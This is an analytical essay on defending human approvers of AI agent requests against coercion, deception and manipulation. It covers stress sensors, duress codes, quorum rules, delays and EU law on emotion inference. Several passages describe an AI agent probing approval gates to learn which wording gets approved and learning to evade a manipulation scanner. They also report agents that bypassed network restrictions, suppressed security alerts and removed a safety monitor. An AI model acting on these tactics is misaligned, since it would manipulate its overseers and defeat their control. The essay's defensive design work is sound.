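A bribed engineer whose approval causes losses has a reason to say that someone threatened her, since coercion could excuse her but bribery would not. Wolotsky and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which insiders give away their login details and then claim they were coerced. They suggest stress detection could provide non-repudiation, or evidence that prevents people from falsely denying responsibility for what they did. If the engineer was calm when she pressed Approve, her claim would be less believable.

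How much a calm reading should lower confidence in her claim depends on the sensor. Suppose that before anyone looks at the recording, her claim is as likely to be true as false. A calm reading would reduce the chance that it is true from 50 to 3 per cent with the error rates from the laptop password experiment, but only to 47 per cent with those of the wristband that Kwon and colleagues tested on nurses.

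Even the 3 per cent figure assumes that a dishonest engineer would be as relaxed as a student watching pleasant pictures, when she might be afraid of getting caught. If the better sensor flagged 60 per cent of dishonest claimants as stressed, a stressed reading would raise the chance that a claim is true only from 50 to 62 per cent.

A duress code entered at the time is better evidence of coercion than a claim made after the company discovers the loss, because the code would normally stop the change and a bribed engineer wants it to go through. But the company shouldn't treat an engineer's failure to use the code as proof that she is lying about being coerced, since a real victim may have been too frightened to use it. Messages or phone records could support her account, though a threat made in person may leave no record and an accomplice could stage a threat.

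### When the AI agent is the adversary

An AI agent that submits requests all day gets thousands of chances to influence the engineer, while a human attacker may get only one. Each of her decisions also gives the agent information about what she will approve. Suppose she approves 60 per cent of requests worded one way and 70 per cent of similar requests worded another way. About 350 requests of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. An agent that submitted all of the company's 10,000 requests a year could make those 700 requests in less than four weeks.

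An agent can learn to game the checks without planning to. If its developers reward it for finishing tasks, training can reinforce whatever wording or timing tends to precede an approval, even if it is manipulative. Penalising the agent whenever a scanner detects manipulation could also teach it to write manipulative messages that the scanner misses.

In the simulations by Pi and colleagues, assistants that planned ahead manipulated users more successfully but received lower manipulation scores. *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with famous faces* found that individual feedback effectively trained people to beat a test based on eye movements, although the test still appeared reliable in the group with the strictest countermeasures. What one agent learns may also reach other agents, as happened through GitHub in the incident with the open-source maintainer.

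To give the agent less to learn from, the company can hide sensor readings, alarms, review times and the reviewer's identity, assign reviewers at random, and keep approvals out of the agent's training rewards. It can also limit how often the agent resubmits a request. Wolotsky and colleagues similarly note that their login allows at most one attempt a minute, which makes attacks that need many guesses impractical.

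But the company can't hide everything from the agent. The agent will usually find out whether a change went live, because its later work depends on that change. An honest agent also needs to know why the engineer refused a request so it can correct the fault.

### Does a known check protect the overseer?

Gupta and Gao designed their key to deter threats against people such as bank managers who can open a vault or flight attendants who can open a cockpit door. The check deters attackers only if they know about it, believe that it works and see no way around it.

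A check can deter people even if it is inaccurate. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily during a real polygraph test than during a fake one they believe is real. It expects the deterrent effect to weaken over time if evidence shows that a technique doesn't work. So a company that relies on an inaccurate check for deterrence needs attackers to trust the check more than its own security staff should.

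The check may make an attacker who doesn't know about it more dangerous, because the engineer can't do what he demands and he may think she is refusing. Publicizing the check wouldn't remove this danger completely. Gupta and Gao's key also requires a spoken password, and they note that an attacker may accuse the user of deliberately saying it wrongly. Stressed users also occasionally produced the correct key, so an attacker who knew this would have a reason to keep threatening the user and make her try again.

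Whether the check reduces injuries overall depends on how many threats it prevents. Let d be the share of threats that it deters, h₀ the chance that a threatened overseer gets hurt without the check, and h₁ the chance with it. The check reduces injuries only if

(1 − d) × h₁ < h₀

For example, if the check raised the chance of injury from 5 to 20 per cent, it would have to deter more than 75 per cent of threats. Gupta and Gao's experiments measured none of these quantities.

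A delay on every high-risk approval would be safer than a lock that responds to fear. The engineer could truthfully tell the caller that she can't shorten it, and he would have less reason to blame her. But he might keep threatening her until the delay ended, so the company would still need a way to discover the threats and help her during that time.

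## What should happen after an alarm, and can approval withstand one coerced overseer?

When an alarm follows an approval, the company has to decide what the gate does next. The best response depends partly on whether the company can undo the action. Suppose the engineer approves a request from the AI agent, and an alarm then suggests that someone has threatened her. If the agent asked to change the order in which staff see refund claims, the company could restore the old order within a minute. If it asked to pay £2 million in refunds to accounts abroad, the company could not get the money back. The table compares five responses, some of which the company could combine.

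| Response | Change to the queue | Payment of £2 million | Danger to the engineer | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse openly | Prevents it | Prevents it | High, because the caller sees that his demand has failed | Someone has to resubmit a sound request |
| Pretend to comply but hold the action | Prevents it | Prevents it | Low until the caller checks, then high | Staff rely on a change that isn't live |
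| Delay | Postpones it | Allows time to investigate | Moderate, because he may threaten her until the delay ends | Hours of waiting |
| Pass the decision to a colleague | Prevents it if the colleague refuses | Prevents it if the colleague refuses | Moderate, because he may blame her or demand the colleague's name | The colleague's time |
| Only alert a security team | Lets it happen, but the team can reverse it | Probably too late | Low if the team is discreet | A phone call |

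For the queue, the company should probably let the change go live and alert the team. The caller gets what he asked for, so he has less reason to hurt the engineer's son. Some customers will wait longer for their refunds until the team restores the old order, which it can do once the family is safe.

An alert alone is too slow to stop the payment. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent that had bypassed network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the alert came after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. A bank transfer could finish long before that. The gate should therefore hold the payment automatically and leave the investigation to people.

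The hold is easiest to hide if every large payment has to wait anyway. If all payments above £10,000 leave at 9 am the next day, the engineer's screen can show the same message with or without an alarm, and the team has the night to reach her and her son before the caller notices that the money hasn't arrived.

Open refusal is more suitable when the alarm points to deception. The engineer who was shown the forged test report isn't being threatened, and she would want to see the evidence. If the gate can't distinguish deception from coercion, it should show nothing unusual until someone has spoken to her in private. A colleague who takes over the decision needs the original records, because the agent's summary could mislead him too.

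The alarm must run where the AI agent can't tamper with it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had suppressed automatic security alerts and another had removed a safety monitor, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### When waiting does harm

Suppose a fault is charging customers twice, at a cost of £1,000 a minute. The agent has written a repair, the engineer approves it and an alarm goes off. Holding the repair for half an hour would cost £30,000. If a malicious repair would cost £500,000, the cost rule justifies the hold only if more than about one alarm in 18 is correct. The stress sensor in the earlier example was correct about once in 223 alarms, so its alarm alone would not justify the hold.

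American security guidance has become less absolute about waiving dual approval in emergencies. An earlier version, which Tenable reproduces, advised against requiring two approvals when public safety or the environment needs an immediate response. The newer wording, in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, only advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring them. This suits AI approvals better, because a blanket exemption would give an attacker a reason to invent an emergency.

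The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) lets staff depart from safety rules in an emergency, but not use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. The payments company could similarly let one engineer immediately pause all charges or restore yesterday's software, while still requiring full approval for the agent's new repair. This works only if pausing is safe, and an agent that balances supply and demand on a power grid may have no harmless way to stop.

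People can also misuse emergency powers. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017) describes how a Germanwings co-pilot in 2015 used an override designed to keep hijackers out of the cockpit to lock out the captain, then deliberately crashed the plane. The override lasted only five minutes, which was long enough. An emergency power at an approval gate should therefore be limited in what it can do as well as how long it lasts.

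### The arithmetic of quorum approval

Some designs can limit the harm from coercion that no alarm detects. One is quorum approval, which requires the consent of at least k out of n overseers. Suppose each overseer has a probability p of being compromised, whether by coercion, deception or manipulation. Compromised overseers approve a harmful request and the others refuse it. If each overseer's risk is independent of the others', the probability that the request gets through is

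P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i overseers from n. With p at 1 per cent, a single approver fails 1 per cent of the time. Two of two fail 0.01 per cent of the time (0.01 × 0.01). With two of three, there are three pairs that could be compromised while the third person is not, and all three could also be compromised:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03 per cent

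The next table compares five rules. In the "shared briefing" column, each overseer's total risk is still 1 per cent, but half of it comes from a false briefing that deceives everyone at once. The last column assumes that each overseer independently refuses 5 per cent of sound requests.

| Approvals required | Harmful request approved, independent risks | Harmful request approved, shared briefing | Sound request blocked |
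|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 0.50% | 9.8% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.51% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 0.50% | 14.3% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.50% | 0.1% |

If the overseers' risks are independent, requiring a second approver cuts the failure rate by a factor of 100. With the shared briefing, a second approver only halves the rate, and a third gives almost no further protection. Even if the briefing accounted for just a tenth of each overseer's risk, both overseers would fail together about 0.11 per cent of the time, or 11 times as often as with independent risks. Overseers should therefore get their information from different sources. For example, one could read the code while another phones the head of finance.

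Requiring everyone to agree makes it easier to block sound requests. An attacker who wants to stop a repair has to coerce only one person under a three-of-three rule, but two under a two-of-three rule. If the overseers' risks are independent, a two-of-three rule lets through about three times as many harmful requests as a two-of-two rule, but it blocks far fewer sound ones.

These figures also assume that an overseer who isn't compromised never misses a harmful change. If each overseer missed one in five, a rule requiring two out of two to approve would still let through 4.3 per cent of harmful changes. Ordinary mistakes would then cause far more bad approvals than coercion.

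A company can enforce a quorum mathematically, so that no administrator can waive it by changing a setting. Pedersen describes a method that Adi Shamir proposed in 1979 for splitting a secret, such as the key that releases approved changes. Suppose the secret is 7 and the software draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives three overseers one point each, at x = 1, 2 and 3, where y is 10, 13 and 16. Any two overseers can combine their points to work out the line and find the 7, but one overseer can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. The real method uses much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic. The computer that combines the points must be out of the agent's reach, because it reconstructs the secret.

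### Attackers who threaten two people

The calculation treats attacks like accidents, but a criminal who needs two approvals can threaten two people. In 1983, robbers at a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport poured a flammable liquid over the two guards who had the keys and combinations to the vault. Both gave in. In 2004, a gang seized the homes of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast who both had keys to the vault. With their families in danger, the men worked a normal day and then let in the thieves, who took £26.5 million.

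Pedersen found no historical documents describing a specific measure against such extreme coercion. Employers concentrated on hiring honest people, but an honest employee may still give in to protect their family.

Requiring two approvals gives the company another chance of a warning. If each victim independently had a 30 per cent chance of signalling safely, the chance that at least one did so would be 51 per cent with two victims and 66 per cent with three. The chances would be lower if each victim feared that a signal would get the other's family hurt.

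Every additional approver is another person with access. After the Germanwings crash, the United States and Canada required two people in the cockpit at all times. Many European pilots objected, partly because the second person might be a crew member who had not gone through the same background checks. European regulators then proposed letting each airline decide.

### What two-person control of nuclear weapons assumes

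The Department of Defense manual requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Both must understand the safety and security requirements and be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures. Anyone with physical access to a weapon must also be certified under a programme that checks their reliability.

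The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), since superseded, states that the two-person rule is meant to stop a lone individual from doing something wrong. The rule assumes at least one of the two people is free and willing to object, so it offers much less protection when someone coerces both.

The requirement that both people understand the task applies well to AI approvals, because a second approver who can't read the refund code can't check it. But nuclear crews can recognise a departure from their written procedures, whereas an AI agent may propose new code with no correct version to compare it with.

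Two-person control also does not cover the most important decision, which is whether to use American nuclear weapons. A separate Department of Defense instruction gives the President sole authority over that decision, and the two-person rule governs only how others handle the weapons. A payments company would have a similar gap if its chief executive could overrule the gate alone, because an attacker could threaten the chief executive instead.

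Independent duplication, in which two people do the same work separately, is a stricter form of two-person control. Pedersen describes ISE-T, an experimental system that has two administrators make the same change on separate copies of a computer system and accepts the change only if the results match. When researchers asked users to create a hidden way into the computer system, each user did it differently, so ISE-T detected every attempt.

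At the payments company, two engineers could each enter the new refund limit from the finance department's original instruction, without seeing the agent's proposal. The gate would release the change only if both figures matched the code. A coerced engineer could not raise the limit alone, though two who colluded could. The method would take a lot of work for a long program, because two people rarely write the same code.

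### Separation, concealment, delays and limits

The launch keys in American missile silos are too far apart for one person to turn both at nearly the same time, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. Putting overseers in separate offices would likewise make it harder for one intruder to threaten both in person. But one person can threaten people in different cities by phone, and the Northern Bank gang used two teams.

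Separation also fails if people at one location are careless. Before the Great Gold Robbery of 1855, a railway kept one key to its safes in London and the other in Folkestone so that nobody could open the safes on the train. An insider gave the thief a wax impression of the London key, and the thief copied the Folkestone key after finding it in an unlocked cupboard.

Keeping approvers' assignments secret makes it harder for an attacker to know whom to threaten. The Brink's-Mat robbers knew which guards to attack because an employee had told them. If the gate secretly draws two approvers from a pool of 20, an attacker who has already threatened two people has only a one-in-190 chance that it picks both. If each resubmitted request triggered a new draw, ten draws would raise that chance to about 5 per cent, so the gate should send resubmitted requests to the same pair. However, keeping the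 same pair gives the attacker longer to discover who they are, and an insider who can see the assignments would defeat the scheme.

Banks have long imposed mandatory delays with time locks, which keep a vault closed until a preset hour even if someone enters the right combination. A delay forces the attacker to control his victims for longer, which gives the company more time to discover the coercion. If the chance of discovery were 5 per cent an hour, a 12-hour delay would give the company a 46 per cent chance of discovering it. Patient attackers might accept that risk, as the Northern Bank gang did when it held hostages overnight and through the next working day.

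An overseer who escapes the attacker during the delay should be able to cancel her approval. But if any overseer could cancel any request, an attacker could coerce one into blocking a sound repair.

Limiting what an approval can release reduces the harm even if every other safeguard fails. If one approval can release at most £20,000, an attacker needs 100 approvals to take £2 million. The gate must add up related requests, or the agent could split a large payment into many small ones. For software, an approval might release a change to 1 per cent of customers, with another approval required before it reaches the rest. This approach doesn't work for actions that do all their damage at once, such as publishing a password.

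### Hiding how each overseer decided

Researchers in electronic voting have studied how voters can disobey a coercer without being detected. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2002) calls a voting scheme coercion-resistant if an adversary can't feasibly determine whether a coerced voter has complied. The adversary can demand a particular vote, tell the voter to abstain or make her reveal her secret keys. Fake voting credentials, like those in the Boston experiment, are one way to meet this standard.

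At a gate with a single approver, the result reveals the decision, whereas an election can hide one person's vote among thousands. A two-of-three rule gives the engineer some cover, as long as the gate shows only the final result. If her two colleagues refuse a change, it fails whatever she does, so the caller can't tell whether she approved it. If he orders her not to approve a sound repair, she can secretly approve it and say her colleagues outvoted her. A three-of-three rule would remove that excuse, because the repair could go live only with her approval.

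This cover works only if the caller can't see her screen or learn how the others decided. It also weakens when he threatens more people. If he orders two of the three overseers to approve a change and it still doesn't go through, he knows that at least one of them defied him or that the gate did not act on their approvals, and he may punish both overseers.

The company also needs a record of who approved what, for audits and investigations. It could encrypt the individual decisions and let only an outside body read them, as in the duress scheme by Harsha and Atallah. But engineers would then find it harder to learn from one another's mistakes, because they could no longer see who approved a faulty change and ask why.

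## Is it lawful and fair to monitor overseers for coercion?

In the European Union, an employer generally may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their facial expressions or typing style. A wristband that detects signs of fear would therefore be legally risky for the payments company, while a scanner that checks only the AI agent's messages would be much safer. Even a lawful check can still be unfair to the engineer.

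### The European ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, "except where the use of the system is intended for medical or safety reasons", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this ban, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). According to Stevens & Bolton, another law firm, the ban covers selling such a system as well as using one, so it affects both the wristband's vendor and the payments company.

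The wording contains no exception for consent, so if the wristband falls under the ban, the company can't make it lawful by getting the engineer's signed consent.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*.

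According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, the guidelines treat inferring that a person is happy as emotion recognition, but not only detecting their smile. They class pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions, so the ban doesn't cover a system that detects when a professional driver is tired.

Stress doesn't clearly belong to either category. A rise in skin conductance is physical, but the company would use it to judge whether the engineer is afraid. Describing the result as a measure of "free intent" instead of fear probably wouldn't avoid the ban. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission also applies the ban to inferring intentions, although the ban's text mentions only emotions.

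The company might rely on the safety exception. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) reports that the Commission wants this exception interpreted narrowly, to exclude general wellbeing, so a system for detecting burnout or depression at work remains prohibited. A wristband that tracked engineers' stress throughout every shift would resemble such a system. The exception would be easier to justify for a sensor worn only during approvals that could endanger lives, such as changes to power grid controls, than for one worn during refund approvals, where the company is mainly protecting money, even though a coercer might also endanger the engineer's family.

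### Three systems at the approval gate

The wristband is the most likely of the three systems to be unlawful, because it would infer the engineer's emotional state at work from signals from her body. The company might argue that a device that only compares skin conductance with a fixed threshold isn't an AI system. That would be harder to argue for a trained model like the one Kwon and colleagues tested on nurses.

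Whether software that times approvals is legal depends on what it measures and what it infers. Freshfields lists keystroke patterns among the biometric data that the ban covers, so software that infers fear from the engineer's typing would probably be prohibited. A rule that requires a second review whenever someone approves a long change within 20 seconds doesn't need to infer emotions. If the vendor added a label such as "anxious" to the same timing data, the company would have to ask whether that data is biometric. This is less clear for the time between opening a page and pressing a button than for typing style.

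The message scanner is the easiest to defend because it examines what the agent wrote, not how the engineer feels. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, even AI that infers emotions from written text falls outside the Article 5(1)(f) ban if it uses no biometric data. The company could therefore also scan the engineer's replies for distress without breaching the ban, but it would collect much more information about her.

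A system outside the ban may still be subject to data-protection law, because a log of how long a named engineer spent on each decision is information about her.

### A proposal that requires consent

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes rules for software that pauses an AI agent and sends its request to a person. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is not a standard, and it expires after six months unless Sato replaces it.

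A companion draft, *The Constitutional AI Protocol (CAP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), prohibits an agent from using biometric signals to infer someone's emotions or identity, or to profile their behaviour, without a valid record of consent. The signals include heart rate variability, skin conductance, gaze, tone of voice and typing rhythm. Sato says this ban and another on manipulation are meant to make two EU prohibitions "globally enforceable rather than EU-jurisdiction-specific". That aim explains why the biometric rule applies everywhere, but not why such inference is wrong.

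The rule also differs from the EU's workplace ban. Sato links it to the provision on identifying people in public spaces by their biometric data, and the draft's table of Article 5 provisions has no row for emotions at work. Sato's rule would allow the company to monitor the engineer's skin conductance if she consented, but under Article 5(1)(f) the company would still need a medical or safety reason.

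Sato presents the escalation mechanism as a way to comply with Article 14, which requires that people be able to understand, monitor and intervene in high-risk AI systems. The article covers what the overseer can see and do. It gives the company a reason to protect her judgement, but a general duty of oversight is unlikely to override a specific ban on reading her emotions.

Without biometric data, Sato's software calculates a "human readiness score" between 0 and 1 before it accepts an approval. With the default weights, the score is

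0.25 × speed + 0.20 × variety + 0.20 × explanations + 0.20 × time worked + 0.15 × emotional signs

Each component is between 0 and 1, and a low value is a warning sign. The speed component falls when the overseer starts deciding unusually fast, and the variety component falls when she gives the same answer many times in a row. The explanations component is the share of recommended written reasons she supplied. The emotional component falls when her response times are erratic, her written reasons sound negative, or she reports a problem herself.

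This score is designed mainly to detect fatigue and could easily miss coercion. Suppose a caller forces the engineer to approve one change in a few seconds early in her shift. Even if she gets 0 for speed and the software treats her response times as erratic, she could get 0.9 for variety, 1 for explanations, 1 for time worked and 0.67 for emotional signs, for a total of 0.68. Sato's software logs a warning only below 0.55, and can suspend approvals only if the score is below 0.40 and there are other signs of fatigue. The company therefore could not justify collecting the score as a check for coercion.

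The software can also warn an overseer about her own emotional state, but only if it detects at least two of the three emotional signs. The warning doesn't block her decision. This respects her judgement, but someone threatening her may see the warning on her screen.

Sato treats the data behind the score as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Japanese law, and requires the software to delete it at the end of each day unless the overseer agrees to longer storage. But the software must record the score with every approval, in a log that Sato recommends keeping for at least 14 months. The overseer never sees the score. A manager who gained access to the log could ask her to explain a number she had no chance to check or dispute.

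### A proposal that refuses approvals from abnormal readings

*LICET* (Pereira, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, takes the opposite approach by making bodily signals a condition of approval. A wearable device records the overseer for at least 60 seconds. The software checks her identity from the electrical signals of her heart, then compares five measurements with her calm baseline: heart rate variability, two features of skin conductance, skin temperature and tremor. If the combined difference is too large, the software must refuse the approval. Pereira acknowledges that the method cannot detect coercion with certainty, and aims to make it harder for an attacker to drug an overseer into appearing calm.

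The draft cites the AI Act's requirements for risk management, logging and human oversight, but doesn't mention Article 5. In an EU workplace, such a system would probably need that article's safety exception, because it uses biometric data to judge whether a worker's intent is free.

Its recommended threshold also seems too strict. For each measurement, the software calculates how many standard deviations it is from the overseer's baseline. If the five measurements vary independently, the combined distance is

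D = √(z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + z₄² + z₅²)

where each z is one of those deviations. The full formula also adjusts for measurements that tend to change together. The software refuses an approval if D is above 2.5. If every measurement is just 1.2 standard deviations from its average, D is about 2.7 and the overseer can't approve anything. If calm readings follow a normal distribution and the baseline is accurate, D would exceed 2.5 in about 28 per cent of calm sessions.

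The draft requires at least five baseline sessions. If each session supplied one value per measurement, five sessions would be too few to calculate the full formula, which needs an estimate of how all five measurements vary together.

Pereira also requires the software to refuse approvals when readings suggest that someone has taken certain drugs, including beta-blockers and opioids. An attacker might use these drugs, but people also take them for heart conditions, anxiety or pain. An engineer who takes the same dose every day might pass because her baseline would reflect it, but one who has just started a new treatment or takes a tablet only on difficult days might fail.

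The software doesn't store the raw measurements in its permanent ledger, which Pereira says protects privacy. But the ledger records the overseer's supposed coercion risk and whether her thinking was impaired. The software's reply to an approval request also contains this information and the reason for any refusal. The AI agent makes the request, so it could learn when its overseer is vulnerable and perhaps which medicines she takes.

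### The case for monitoring

Monitoring could protect an engineer who is too frightened to ask for help. If the company doesn't notice the threat, she has to deal with the caller alone and may later be blamed for the approval. Well-designed monitoring could prompt the company to offer help discreetly. It could also protect customers, who didn't choose the engineer and can't check her decisions.

People with unusual power already accept more scrutiny than others. The US military certifies the reliability of people who have access to nuclear weapons, and the Commission's guidelines allow for systems that detect fatigue in pilots. The company can reasonably ask an engineer whose approval can release millions of pounds to accept more scrutiny than a colleague who approves changes to a button's colour.

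These precedents support only some kinds of scrutiny. A fatigue detector detects a state that directly impairs a pilot, but a stressed engineer may still be making an excellent decision. The evidence that bodily sensors can distinguish coercion from ordinary strain is also weak, and an ineffective check intrudes on her without protecting her or the customers.

### Consent, errors and misuse

The engineer depends on the company for her income, so she may not feel free to refuse a wristband. Sato's consent records can show when she agreed, for what purpose and until what date, but not whether she feared losing her job. The company could therefore pressure her into being monitored for coercion, then use the record to justify the monitoring. Her choice would be more meaningful if she could refuse without giving a reason and keep her pay, her prospects and equally interesting work. Even then,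 she might worry that refusing would look suspicious.

Monitoring may produce false alarms mainly for particular people. A panic attack or a hot flush can raise skin conductance even when nobody is threatening the person. Darker skin absorbs more of the light that wristbands use to measure the pulse, so a vendor should show that its device works equally well on different skin tones. Timing software can also disadvantage people with disabilities. An engineer who uses a screen reader may take longer to review a change, and one who has difficulty typing may write very short explanations despite knowing the code well.

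Comparing each person with her own baseline removes some of this unfairness, but not when a condition comes and goes. Suppose a check wrongly flags 2 per cent of approvals by most engineers but 8 per cent of approvals by an engineer with panic disorder. If each makes 500 approvals a year, most engineers would have about 10 false alarms and she would have 40. An average false-alarm rate for the whole staff would hide this difference. The company should look for such differences before it uses a check, although a small team may have too few people with a given condition to measure the differences reliably.

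Forty private phone calls a year after alarms could embarrass the engineer, reveal her condition to colleagues and make her reluctant to take on important reviews. Calling everyone after a random selection of approvals would make each call less revealing, but it would cost more, and engineers might start giving routine answers.

The company will also be tempted to use the data for other purposes. A log of review times collected to detect coercion shows who works slowly, so a manager may want it for performance reviews. Once engineers suspect the log is being used this way, they may leave pages open to seem careful or rush to seem productive, which would make it less useful for detecting coercion.

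Managers may be the source of the pressure, so they should have no access to alarms or individual timing data. A small team outside the engineer's chain of command could hold the records, under a written rule against using them for discipline or promotion. The rule would need an exception for investigating suspected crimes, such as bribery. Without clear limits, the company could use that exception to search everyone's records after any loss.

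### When the overseer insists that she is acting freely

Suppose an alarm leads to a private call, and the engineer says that nobody has threatened her and the refund change is sound. The company can't tell from her answer alone whether she is telling the truth, is too frightened to speak openly, or believes a forged test report.

Holding the engineer's change interferes with her freedom less than a bank interferes with a customer's when it blocks his payment. The customer is spending his own money and can reasonably say that the risk is his to take. The engineer is using authority that the company gave her, and other people will bear most of the harm if she is wrong. The company can require a second approval without disrespecting her, but telling an honest professional that she doesn't know her own mind is much more serious.

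The company can often avoid making that judgement by looking at the action instead. Sato's companion draft does this for prohibited actions. The software checks each human approval against a list of prohibitions before acting on it, refuses any prohibited action regardless of who approved it, and lets the person submit a different decision. The payments company could hold a change because it raises the refund limit to £50,000 and the head of finance hasn't confirmed that he wants this. The engineer could check that reason and disprove it if it were wrong, but she would find it very hard to disprove a claim that she seemed afraid. Pereira's system would give her a reason like the claim about fear, and the draft describes no way to appeal.

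If the engineer says she is acting freely, someone who didn't see the alarm should review the change from the original records. The hold should have a time limit, and she should be able to add evidence. If the reviewer finds the change sound, the company can release it despite any remaining worry about her. The company can keep offering her help without making her prove that she is calm.

If a refusal is suspicious, the company can give the request to another overseer, who decides independently. It should never treat the refusal as an approval on the grounds that the first overseer would have agreed if nobody had threatened her.

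The case is harder if the engineer confirms the threat and begs the company to let a payment of £2 million go through. Her wish deserves great weight because her son could be hurt. But customers may lose the money, and she can't accept that loss on their behalf. The company should get advice from people experienced in hostage situations. It should also decide its general policy and tell overseers what it is before they take the job.

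### The least intrusive check for each purpose

A fair system would use the effective check that reveals the least about the engineer. For deception and manipulation, this usually means examining the agent's messages. Sato would require the gate to list options in random or alphabetical order and to describe their consequences without judging them or suggesting urgency. For example, it could say that an action will delete a booking, but not that it will "unfortunately" do so. If the agent's description breaks this rule, the gate would replace it with a neutral one and keep both versions.

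Sato's separate ban on manipulation might not protect an overseer as well. It applies only if the agent tries to influence someone, exploits that person's bias, emotional weakness or lack of information, and benefits itself or the party it acts for at that person's material expense. When an agent manipulates the engineer into approving harmful refunds, the company or its customers bear most of the loss, so the case may not meet the last condition. A company that borrows this definition should extend it to cover harm to others.

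The table suggests a starting point for each purpose.

| Purpose | Least intrusive check | Information needed about the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Expose deception by the agent | Compare its claims with the code and logs, and confirm the request with the person it names | None |
| Limit manipulation by the agent | Require neutral wording and scan the agent's messages | None |
| Prevent fatigue | Limit everyone's hours and number of approvals | Working hours and number of decisions |
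| Let a coerced overseer ask for help | A duress code that she can choose to use | Only the signal she sends |
| Stop a harmful action if she can't signal | A delay and a second approver for every action of that kind | Who approved the action |
| Investigate a specific suspicion | A private conversation with someone outside her chain of command | Her answers and the records of that approval |

Most of these checks apply to every request or every engineer, so they don't single anyone out. Even a duress code needs limits on how the employer responds, because an engineer may not use the code if she expects her employer to search her phone or question her family.

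A wristband should be a last resort. Before introducing one, the company should have a legal basis for it and evidence from a voluntary trial that it detects coercion the other checks miss. The company should then use it only for approvals that could lead to deaths, and anyone who prefers not to wear it should be able to have a second person review the action instead.
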